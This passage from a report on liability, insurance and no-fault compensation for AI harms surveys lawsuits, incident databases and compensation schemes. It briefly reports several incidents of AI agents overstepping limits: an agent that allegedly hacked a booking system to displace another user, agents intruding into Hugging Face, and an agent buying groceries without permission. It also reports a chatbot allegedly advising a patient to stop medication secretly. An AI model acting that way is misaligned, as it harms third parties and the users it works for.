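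Henson finds that standard business insurance policies are poorly suited to harm from algorithms. They typically do not cover mental and emotional harm, exclude sexual misconduct, and define narrowly the events that trigger payment. General liability insurance is more likely to cover a death or physical injury than a delusion, but the insurer may argue that a deliberate design choice was not an accident. Meta's insurers made that argument in Delaware to avoid paying for the company's defence in the social media lawsuits.

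Two common insurance terms reduce what is left for the plaintiff. Many professional and technology policies deduct defence costs from the policy limit, so if the developer's lawyers spend $2 million of a $5 million policy, $3 million remains. Many also cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a bankrupt app maker stops paying premiums, a user who sues the following year may find no insurance.

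### Insurers' AI exclusions

Most older policies did not mention AI, so an injury caused by AI could be covered if it met the policy's ordinary terms. In 2025, insurers began moving to exclude AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for its directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use or development of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions.

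Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for wrongs such as defamation, so a policy with that exclusion could still pay for a death. There seem to be no public data on how many policies now contain either exclusion.

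These exclusions matter most for claims against small developers and deployers. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice and the clinic's insurance policy excludes generative AI, the patient can collect only from the clinic's own assets or from another defendant.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling a policy backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. Such policies often pay when a system performs worse than promised, which protects the policyholder but does not necessarily compensate anyone else the system injures.

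Frontier labs have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. Doing so would be adequate for most lawsuits but would not increase what victims of a catastrophe could collect.

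### Should developers have to insure?

A company with few assets has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. The app maker in the earlier example would have to pay at least $2 million for full cover (2 percent of $100 million), but without insurance it would lose only $200,000 on average (2 percent of $10 million). If the law required it to insure, and the insurer cut the premium by $1 million in return for the $500,000 safety measure, the company would adopt the measure.

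Several governments already require insurance for particular dangers. California makes companies that test driverless cars show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or another guarantee. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left the requirement out of its 2022 liability proposal but promised to reconsider it later. Weil, the advocate of strict liability, would require AI developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models are.

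The main objection is that insurers have too little data on losses to set a price. Suppose an insurer covers 200 app makers, each with a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $50 million claim. It should expect one claim every two and a half years on average, but there is a 14 percent chance of no claims in the first five years. The insurer might then conclude that the risk was negligible, and by that time the apps would be running on different models.

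Insurers have covered new risks with little data before. When the United States first required nuclear power plants to carry insurance in 1957, private insurers offered $60 million per plant, and the government promised to cover losses above that, up to a limit. Insurers can make up for some missing knowledge by adding a large safety margin to the price, but this doesn't solve the problem of one faulty model harming the customers of thousands of policyholders at the same time. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

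It is also uncertain whether insurers would make developers safer. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to reduce their customers' risks. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same, which gives the careless one even less reason to improve.

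A modest insurance requirement would be easier for insurers to price than one meant for catastrophes. If every chatbot app had to carry $5 million of insurance, the family with the $3 million loss in the opening table could find a lawyer even if the app maker had no other money. Insurers would have to offer this coverage without AI exclusions, and a legislature would need to decide whether the requirement applied to someone who publishes a model for free.

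## Which AI harms reach court and which do not

A law firm's expected fee must exceed its cost, and this condition suggests which kinds of AI harm will reach court. The damages in this table are rough estimates for one victim. The last column shows whether the likely result is based on actual cases (evidence) or only on reasoning from the condition (inference).

| Harm | Typical damages | Hardest thing to prove | Do claims pool? | Who can pay | Likely result | Basis |
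|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or grave injury linked to a chatbot | Millions | That the chatbot caused it | Pretrial work only | Large developers, but not every app maker | Individual suit | Evidence, though no verdict yet |
| Crash of an automated vehicle | Millions for a death, thousands for a dent | What the car detected and should have done | Rarely | Manufacturer, driver's insurer | Individual suit or settlement | Evidence |
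| Wrong medical advice | Nothing to millions | That better advice would have prevented the injury | Rarely | Developer, clinic's insurer | Individual suit if the injury is grave, otherwise nothing | Evidence for grave injuries, inference for the rest |
| Refusal of care by an insurer's algorithm | Thousands to about $150,000 | That software made the decision | Possibly | Insurer | Class action | Evidence, outcome undecided |
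| Discrimination in hiring or housing | Hundreds to tens of thousands | That the software caused the rejection | Often | Employer, landlord, software company | Class or collective action, or nothing | Evidence from a few cases |
| Defamation by a chatbot | Usually little | That someone believed it and a loss followed | No | Developer | Nothing, unless the loss is large and documented | One decided case, otherwise inference |
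| Deepfake abuse | Great distress, little financial loss | Who made the image | Rarely | Often nobody | Public enforcement only | Mostly inference |
| Small consumer loss | $10 to $1,000 | Usually little | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Seller or developer | Small claim, class action or nothing | Evidence |
| Damage by an autonomous agent to third parties | Trivial to millions | Carelessness | Sometimes | Developer, or the business using the agent | Settlement, or suit by a large company | Mostly inference |
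| Harm spread thinly over millions | A few dollars or less | That any particular person lost anything | In theory | Developer | Public enforcement or nothing | Inference |

### Deaths, crashes and medical advice

Lawyers evidently look for severe injuries. Edelson PC (2026), the firm representing Adam Raine's parents, published a list of its AI cases in May. Apart from the copyright cases, they concern suicides, a murder, stalking and a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people. The list advertises one firm, but it fits the prediction. The seven Tumbler Ridge suits may also need less evidence of carelessness than most. The complaints allege that OpenAI's safety team identified the shooter as a threat eight months before the shooting, and the company has acknowledged that it did not alert the police.

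Serious crashes involving automated cars also reach court, as in the Benavides suit against Tesla. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior says that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. In the simplest cases, then, the plaintiff would not need to hire an engineer to prove fault. Manufacturers also have good reason to settle. In 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million without a trial.

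Whether harm from an AI's medical advice reaches court depends almost entirely on how badly the patient was hurt. Bowen Wan, 31, took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug. Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, they allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan in January to cut the dose to zero over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test found 0.64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre of blood, while the laboratory range was 3 to 14.

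That measurement gives the Wans firmer evidence of causation than families have in the suicide cases, because an expert can connect a low drug level with a higher risk of seizures. But they have to show that without the chatbot, she would have kept taking the drug or stopped more safely. She already wanted to stop because she thought the drug affected her speech. The drug's label calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so OpenAI could argue that 25 days was not too fast. People who take their medication as prescribed also sometimes die this way.

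Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, in which a man says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Someone who follows bad advice but recovers after a few days in hospital is unlikely to find a lawyer. If the losses were $30,000, the lawyer's expected fee at the standard example's odds would be $4,800, which would pay a medical expert for about ten hours.

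### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, private insurance that the US government funds mainly for older people. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after a few weeks, and his family says they then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died the following year. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off care. The company has said the tool does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

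In the standard example, a law firm would expect a fee of only $24,000 from a $150,000 loss, so the patients need a class action. Their lawyers have also found a legal theory that is fairly cheap to prove. A judge ruled that federal law displaced several of their claims, but let them sue for breach of contract because the plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients therefore have to prove who or what made the decisions, but not that the program was inaccurate.

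That theory also determines what evidence the patients can get. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, as well as records from the company's AI review board. She refused the patients' request for the source code, data and rules because the contract claims did not depend on them. The patients therefore don't have to pay an engineer to examine the code, but the case may end without anyone learning how often the program was wrong.

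Damages could still divide the class. Paying a doctor $500 an hour to review 10,000 patients' files, at two hours each, would cost $10 million. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes an alternative based on the "price premium" that every member allegedly overpaid for a plan without the promised review by doctors. An economist could calculate it for the whole class at once. Most of the money might then go to people who never had a claim refused, while a family like the Lokkens would recover little of what it spent. The plaintiffs have also proposed measuring damages by the breach itself, which would suit such families better but cost more to prove.

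In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts will not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court had not yet decided whether to certify a class. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until September 14, almost three years after they sued, to submit expert evidence on certification. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, counts surviving the motion to dismiss and obtaining internal documents as the plaintiffs' main achievements so far.

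### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent an apartment using a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent. The landlord rejected her because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and others brought a class action in 2022, alleging that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it did not account for vouchers. Vouchers cover more than 73 percent of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein, one of her law firms.

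SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department supported the plaintiffs on this point and that the judge let the claims proceed. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million and agreed not to score applicants who use vouchers. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) dismissed the claims, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

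According to Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*, the judge capped fees and expenses at $1.1 million, while the plaintiffs' lawyers valued their time at about $1.53 million and spent another $24,000 on expenses. They earned roughly 70 cents for each dollar of their time in a case that succeeded. If they had given themselves an even chance of success at the start, they would have expected 35 cents. The low expenses also suggest that they settled before paying for much expert evidence.

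Two nonprofit legal organisations worked on the case, and the change to SafeRent's scoring may have mattered more to them than the fee. A for-profit firm would have reason to avoid a similar suit unless the class or the losses were larger. The applicants suing Workday over its hiring software are also proceeding as a group, but a far larger one.

### Defamation and deepfakes

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, before trial.

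Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) lists the court's three reasons for ruling against Walters. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless or worse, and he admitted that he had suffered no loss. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to avoid such errors led the industry, and Walters offered no expert of his own. Hiring an engineer to testify might have cost him $98,000 at the rates in the earlier budget. But his claim would still have failed because he had no damages, so the cost of litigation does not explain this defeat.

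Claims like this would face a similar obstacle in England and Wales, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that a chatbot may give each user a different answer, so it is hard to show how many people saw a false statement. A business that loses customers has a better case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 and says customers cancelled contracts after reading a false claim in Google's AI search summary that the state was suing the company.

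Victims of deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, often have nobody worth suing. A teenager whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of her may have a strong claim, but the classmate has no money and a family insurance policy will probably exclude deliberate acts. Other abusers are anonymous. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. It found that the incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes, which seemed to provoke the strongest demands for legislation.

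Much of that legislation relies on public enforcement. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. It does not let victims sue for damages. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let them recover at least $150,000, but they would collect little from someone who cannot pay. Victims have a better chance of collecting damages when a rich company's own product makes the images. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised pictures of her that its chatbot, Grok, had produced.

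### Autonomous agents and purely financial losses

Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person could hardly claim more than the price of the class. An agent could do far more damage to a business, which might still be unable to recover its losses.

Under the economic-loss rule, someone in most states who suffers only a financial loss, with no injury or property damage, usually cannot recover it through a negligence or products liability claim. Judges worry that without the rule, one accident could create liability to an endless chain of people. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in *Southern California Gas Leak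 Cases* (2019).

If an AI agent shut down a payment service for a day and 10,000 shops lost $5,000 each, or $50 million in total, a negligence claim by the shops would probably fail, even if the proof were simple and the developer were rich. Cheaper litigation would not help them. The payment service might have a stronger claim if the agent damaged its equipment or, in some courts, its data.

The rule does not block claims for breach of contract or fraud, or claims under statutes that cover financial losses. A federal computer crime law, for example, lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue someone who intentionally entered its systems without permission. But if the agent acted on its own initiative, the victim would have to show that the developer or user intended the intrusion. Large companies can afford to test such claims. Amazon, for example, sued the AI company Perplexity in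 November 2025 over a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts. Smaller victims may depend on public officials. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, according to Axios.

### Harm too thin to sue over

If AI-written reviews led 50 million shoppers to overpay by $2 each, the shoppers would lose $100 million in total, but nobody would sue individually over $2. A class action would need to identify the shoppers who had believed the reviews, and few people keep evidence of that.

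Federal courts also require each person claiming damages to have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had been sent to other businesses recover damages for the error. People whom an AI system has exposed to a risk but not harmed would also have trouble showing standing to claim damages. State courts can apply looser rules, and public officials can sue without identifying an injured consumer.

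### How many recorded incidents lead to a lawsuit

The best available counts suggest that about a fifth of recorded AI incidents involve some action by courts or police. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the responses reported in one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three databases.

| Database | Entries | Court or police action | Share |
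|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | 253 | 21% |
| AIAAIC Repository | 1,478 | 269 | 18% |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 7,027 | 1,113 | 16% |

The share of incidents that led to a civil suit could be higher or lower than this figure. The category includes arrests and prosecutions as well as lawsuits, which inflates the figure. But Popchanovska and colleagues read only the first article listed for each incident, so they would have missed most suits filed later.

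A more serious problem is that the databases rely on news reports. Journalists often hear about a harm because of a lawsuit, so incidents that end in court are more likely to be recorded. They are unlikely to report on a job applicant who never learns why an employer rejected her. The proportion of all AI harms that leads to a suit is almost certainly far below a fifth.

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database with 559 federal court opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 14.9 percent of incidents but only 4.7 percent of opinions. The second figure somewhat understates their share of opinions about AI harms, because the 559 include opinions in which AI was only a tool in the litigation, such as those about briefs with invented citations. Without those, these harms account for 22 of 342 opinions, or 6.4 percent, which is still less than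 half their share of incidents.

Intellectual property cases make up 135 of the 342 opinions but have no real counterpart in the incident data. Another 8.5 percent of the incidents involve disinformation, surveillance and mass influence, which have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Both findings fit the filing condition, since copyright owners can collect a fixed sum for each work and victims of disinformation usually cannot show an individual loss. Of the 150 opinions with individuals as plaintiffs, 37 were in class actions, and 25 of those relied on consumer protection law, as one would expect if people with small losses sue mainly as a group.

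The comparison has large gaps. It covers only federal courts, while most of the ChatGPT death suits are in California's state courts. A case that settles early may produce no opinion, and a long one may produce several. The search also required the words "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", so it could miss a case that refers only to an "algorithm". Other counts leave out different cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) charts incidents alongside suits from George Washington University's database of AI litigation, but excludes cases about vehicles, hiring and credit scoring unless they involve generative AI.

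A better study would start from a sample of people who used or encountered AI systems, whether or not they had complained. No one seems to have done this for AI, but researchers did it for medicine by reviewing about 31,000 records of hospital stays in New York in 1984. Fewer than 2 percent of the injuries they attributed to negligence had led to a malpractice claim.

### Other reasons for missing suits

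One way to tell whether cost is keeping a type of harm out of court is to ask whether victims would sue if someone else paid. The shops in the payment example would lose even with a free lawyer. So would many people harmed by an insurer's algorithm, because the federal law that governs most employer health plans lets patients recover the benefit the insurer refused, but usually not damages for the injury or death that followed. Section 230 also stopped some suits over recommendation algorithms before any court considered whether the algorithm had caused harm.

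Weak law is a less convincing explanation when the harm is discrimination. Yu and Hutson suggest that plaintiffs often have to prove a discriminatory motive, which is very hard with an opaque system. Constitutional claims against the government do require that proof, but the main federal laws on employment and housing also let private plaintiffs sue over a practice with an unjustified discriminatory effect, whatever the motive, and let winners recover their lawyers' fees. Suicide cases rest on much less settled law, yet families have filed dozens of them. The size of the damages explains this contrast better than the state of the law.

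Private settlements hide some claims. A Denver defence lawyer told Law Week Colorado (*Courts consider*) that several chatbot cases filed in Colorado had "resolved quickly", and a company that pays before anyone files a lawsuit leaves no public record. Some harms that seem never to reach court may therefore have led to compensation. This is plausible for a badly injured pedestrian, who can credibly threaten to sue, but a company has little reason to pay a rejected tenant who cannot find a lawyer.

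Many victims also do not know that an AI system harmed them, which makes the effect of cost hard to isolate. The tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by applying a second time with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The federal employment commission sued, and in 2023 the company paid $365,000 to settle. That came to less than $1,900 for each of more than 200 applicants, so even if they had known why they were rejected, few of them could have hired a lawyer.

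## No-fault compensation funds

A right to sue is of little use to someone who cannot find a lawyer. A no-fault compensation fund could pay such people without proof that anyone was careless. In return, claimants usually accept fixed or capped sums, and many schemes also take away their right to sue.

The size of the loss mainly determines who gains from this bargain. Suppose a fund pays losses up to $250,000, covers lawyers' fees separately and accepts three claims in four. Someone who has lost $200,000 would receive $150,000 on average from the fund. She would get nothing in court, because a law firm in the standard example needs damages of $2.5 million to break even. A family with a $3 million loss would receive an average of only $187,500 from the fund, compared with $720,000 from a lawsuit with a 40 percent chance of success and a 40 percent fee. The family might still prefer the fund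 if it needed money quickly or the developer was close to bankruptcy.

### The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program

The best-known American no-fault fund, which covers vaccine injuries, was created to protect the supply of vaccines. The law professor Engstrom, in *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, counts 24 suits over vaccine injuries in 1980 and 144 in 1985. By 1986 only two of eight manufacturers still made the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Some plaintiffs' lawyers accused the companies of deliberately causing a shortage, but Congress created the fund that year. The leading AI developers show no sign of leaving their market over lawsuits, so legislators have less reason to offer them the same protection.

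The money comes from a federal tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a shot against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. Every manufacturer pays the same rate, however safe its product.

A person injured by a vaccine files a petition with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Her opponent is the health secretary, so she does not have to get documents from the manufacturer. A special master, a court officer who specialises in vaccine cases, decides the claim, sometimes without a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that she can prove causation in two ways.

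A claimant can prove causation more cheaply by using the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If she had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of a whooping cough vaccination, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For an injury outside the table, she needs a medical theory connecting it to the vaccine, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

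A successful petitioner receives medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, according to a presentation by HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that helps run the program. The program pays a fixed $250,000 for a death and does not award punitive damages.

The fund pays the petitioner's lawyer a reasonable fee, and the lawyer cannot take a share of the award. It also pays the fee when the petitioner loses, if the petitioner acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for the claim. By August 2026 it had made 6,318 payments to lawyers in dismissed cases, totaling $137 million, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Lawyers can therefore accept a reasonable claim even if the damages are small.

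Anyone claiming more than $1,000 must go through the program before suing a vaccine manufacturer. They can sue after rejecting the program's judgment, or after withdrawing their petition if the special master has not decided within 240 days. But few people have much to gain by leaving the program, because the law generally bars suits over unavoidable side effects, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that it bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

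| Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Petitions since 1988 | 30,096 |
| Petitions compensated | 13,310 |
| Petitions dismissed | 13,360 |
| Paid to petitioners | $5.02 billion |
| Average time to a decision | 2 to 3 years |
| Petitions pending in September 2025 | More than 3,400 |

The dismissals include about 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism, which the special masters rejected after hearing test cases. Of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 that have since ended, 74 percent led to compensation. Most of the compensated petitioners settled with the government, which did not concede that a vaccine had caused the injury.

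### Why the program is slow

Congress told the special masters to decide claims within 240 days. Engstrom found that petitions often took years, longer than ordinary tort cases took to reach judgment. Calculating damages tended to add another year or two. She acknowledges that she could rarely show the program did worse than the courts on similar claims. *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that the program seemed easier for claimants than a tort suit but was slower and harder than Congress had expected.

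The vaccine compensation program removed the question of fault but not the question of causation, which is often the hardest in a vaccine case. The injury table helps only people whose injuries are on it, so the two sides still dispute causation for other injuries. The law also allows only eight special masters, though petitions rose by 62 percent between fiscal years 2015 and 2025.

The contents of the table depend on policy as well as science. *No-fault vaccine insurance*, a review of the early years, found that the program had compensated people for injuries that scientists did not recognise as effects of the whooping cough vaccine. According to GAO, changes to the table in the 1990s made compensation easier to get for some people but harder for a larger number.

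The health secretary can change the table by regulation. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office and has started an initiative on vaccine injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. The Congressional Research Service mentions speculation that he may try to add autism to the table. An official in charge of a table of AI injuries would face pressure from developers as well as victims.

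A less generous fund can be nearly useless to claimants. People who blame a COVID-19 vaccine for an injury must use a separate program. It does not pay their lawyers or compensate them for pain and suffering, and it gives them only a year to file. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the program had received 14,760 claims of all kinds, decided 8,004, found 149 eligible and paid 90. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, but claimants without lawyers paid by the program or a presumption of causation would have struggled to prove good ones.

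### How much of the money reaches victims

Supporters of no-fault funds often point out how much tort money goes to lawyers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that victims receive roughly 50 percent of tort payments and 85 percent of payments from the vaccine program. He cites only the Congressional Budget Office's *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability* (2003) for these figures.

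The figure for tort is about right. The consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin estimated that injured people received 46 percent of what the American tort system cost in 2002. A later estimate for the Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform put their share at 53 percent. In both estimates, the total cost includes insurers' overheads and the fees of both sides' lawyers.

The figure for the vaccine program does not match its early or recent years. This table uses HRSA's record of payments from the fund.

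| Fiscal years | Share paid to petitioners | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 2003 | 95% | $765,000 |
| 2025 | 69% | $138,000 |
| 1989 to August 2026 | 89% | $378,000 |

The share has fallen because awards have shrunk while lawyers' bills have grown. Most petitions now concern flu shots, and many come from adults with shoulder injuries rather than children who need care for life. A fund for small AI injuries would probably have the same problem, since a lawyer can spend as many hours on a $50,000 claim as on a large one.

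These shares also leave out the cost of special masters, government lawyers and medical reviewers, whom Congress funds separately. If they cost $50 million a year, close to recent appropriations, about 56 percent of the program's total spending in 2025 went to injured people, which is not much better than tort. The program's larger advantage is that it pays people whose claims are too small to attract a contingency lawyer.

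### Workers' compensation, New Zealand and nuclear power

Other schemes strike the bargain differently.

| Scheme | Who pays | What the claimant must show | Can she sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine program | Manufacturers, through a tax on each dose | A covered vaccine caused the injury | Only after using the program, and rarely with success |
| US workers' compensation | Employers, usually through insurance | The injury arose from her work | Not her employer, usually with an exception for deliberate harm |
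| New Zealand's accident scheme | Employers, earners, vehicle owners and taxpayers | An accident injured her, or she has another covered injury | Only for punitive damages |
| Price-Anderson Act, US nuclear power | Reactor operators, through insurance and a shared pool | The nuclear accident caused her loss, and sometimes fault | Yes, but the law caps the total paid |

Most American states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. It pays medical costs and typically about two-thirds of lost wages, up to a limit, but nothing for pain and suffering. When the Supreme Court upheld New York's law in 1917, it reasoned that workers had given up larger awards in exchange for "moderate compensation in all cases of injury" (quoted in Engstrom). A warehouse worker injured by a robot can already claim from her employer without proving what went wrong. She can usually also sue the robot's developer,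 because workers' compensation bars lawsuits only against the employer.

New Zealand's no-fault scheme has covered nearly all accidents since 1974, including those to visitors. It pays 80 percent of lost earnings, up to a limit. Someone hit by a driverless car does not need to find out whether the software, the owner or another driver was at fault. But the scheme covers mental injury only in limited circumstances and excludes most suicides, so it would probably not help the parents of the 19-year-old. Engstrom doubts that New Zealand is a good guide to how a US fund would work. New Zealand had fewer than 100 arguably serious medical malpractice claims a year when it adopted the scheme, and its public services already met many injured people's needs.

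The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents, is closer to compulsory insurance than to a no-fault fund. Victims still go to court, but after a sufficiently serious accident the operator gives up the defence that it was careful. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of insurance. If that runs out, all reactor operators must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider what to do about losses above the limit.

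This arrangement gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. It might suit frontier AI developers for the same reason, but there are far fewer of them than the country's 90 or so reactors. Ten developers contributing $166 million each would raise only about $1.7 billion, so each would have to promise much more for the pool to cover a catastrophe.

### Road deaths after no-fault

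People may take less care when nobody can sue them. No-fault car insurance, which about 16 American states adopted in the 1970s, offers a test of this. Drivers in those states claimed from their own insurers after less serious crashes and could no longer sue for pain and suffering unless an injury was serious enough.

In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes compared road deaths in states with and without no-fault laws, before and after the laws took effect. She estimated that the laws had increased deaths by 2 to 5 percent where the limits on suing were mild, and by as much as 10 to 15 percent where they were strict. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found no increase. David Loughran's 2001 study for RAND also found no significant effect. But in 2004 Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia used data from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws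 had increased deaths by about 10 percent.

The studies disagree partly because much else changed at the same time. Speed limits fell in 1974, and some states made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault. Cohen and Dehejia tried to separate those effects, but states chose whether to adopt the laws, and trends in traffic deaths may already have been different in the states that did. A modest increase in deaths is plausible but not established.

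Drivers are also an imperfect model for AI developers. A reckless driver risks dying in a crash, and insurance already pays most of what he would owe in a lawsuit. A developer's managers are in no physical danger from their chatbot, so the prospect of paying may influence them more. It therefore matters who pays into the fund and how much.

### Workplace deaths and employers' premiums

Workers' compensation may have saved lives. In work published in 1989 and 1990, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi combined federal records of workplace deaths in the early 1980s with a national survey of workers. They compared jobs in states with more and less generous benefits, adjusting for differences between industries and workers. Death rates were lower where benefits were more generous, and Moore and Viscusi estimated that the rates would have been up to a third higher without workers' compensation.

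They favour the explanation that higher benefits make accidents more expensive for employers. Insurers base a large employer's premium partly on its own claims record, so preventing an injury saves it money. Deaths are also a better measure of safety than minor injuries, which workers report more often when benefits rise.

But no state in the data had abolished workers' compensation, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the differences that Moore and Viscusi observed. They also did not compare workers' compensation with lawsuits. Studies of the original switch from lawsuits to workers' compensation disagree. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after the switch, while Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Fishback suggested that miners, who were hard to supervise, took more risks once they were sure of compensation.

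These results are consistent with each other if employers take more care when their own payments rise with the injuries they could prevent. The vaccine tax provides no such incentive, because a manufacturer pays the same rate regardless of how many injuries its vaccines cause. Vaccine makers still need a regulator's approval before they can sell a vaccine, but most AI developers can sell their products without such approval.

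### Proposals for self-driving cars and AI agents

The most detailed proposals concern automated vehicles. In 2018 the law professor Tracy Pearl proposed a national fund, financed by a charge on vehicle sales, for people injured in crashes of self-driving cars. In return for protection from lawsuits, manufacturers would share data and take part in efforts to improve designs.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 that manufacturers pay for all bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, once these made up about a quarter of the vehicles on the road. Victims would claim from a fund that the manufacturers financed and would lose the right to sue them. An injured pedestrian would only have to show that the car was involved in her injury, which is usually obvious, and would not need an engineer to show that its software was defective.

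In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) considers a fund for harm caused by AI agents. He suggests starting with a narrow pilot, such as one for unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. One of his examples is OpenAI's Operator agent, which spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. A bank statement and a log of his instructions would be enough to prove a claim like that, and a fund could settle it in days. The claim is too small to justify hiring a lawyer and probably below the pilot's minimum, but the same evidence would prove a claim for a $3,000 purchase.

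Haykel argues that a fund need only verify that a harm occurred and falls within a covered category. This is nearly true for unauthorised purchases but much too optimistic for deaths and illnesses, as the vaccine program's experience with causation shows.

### What would count as an AI injury?

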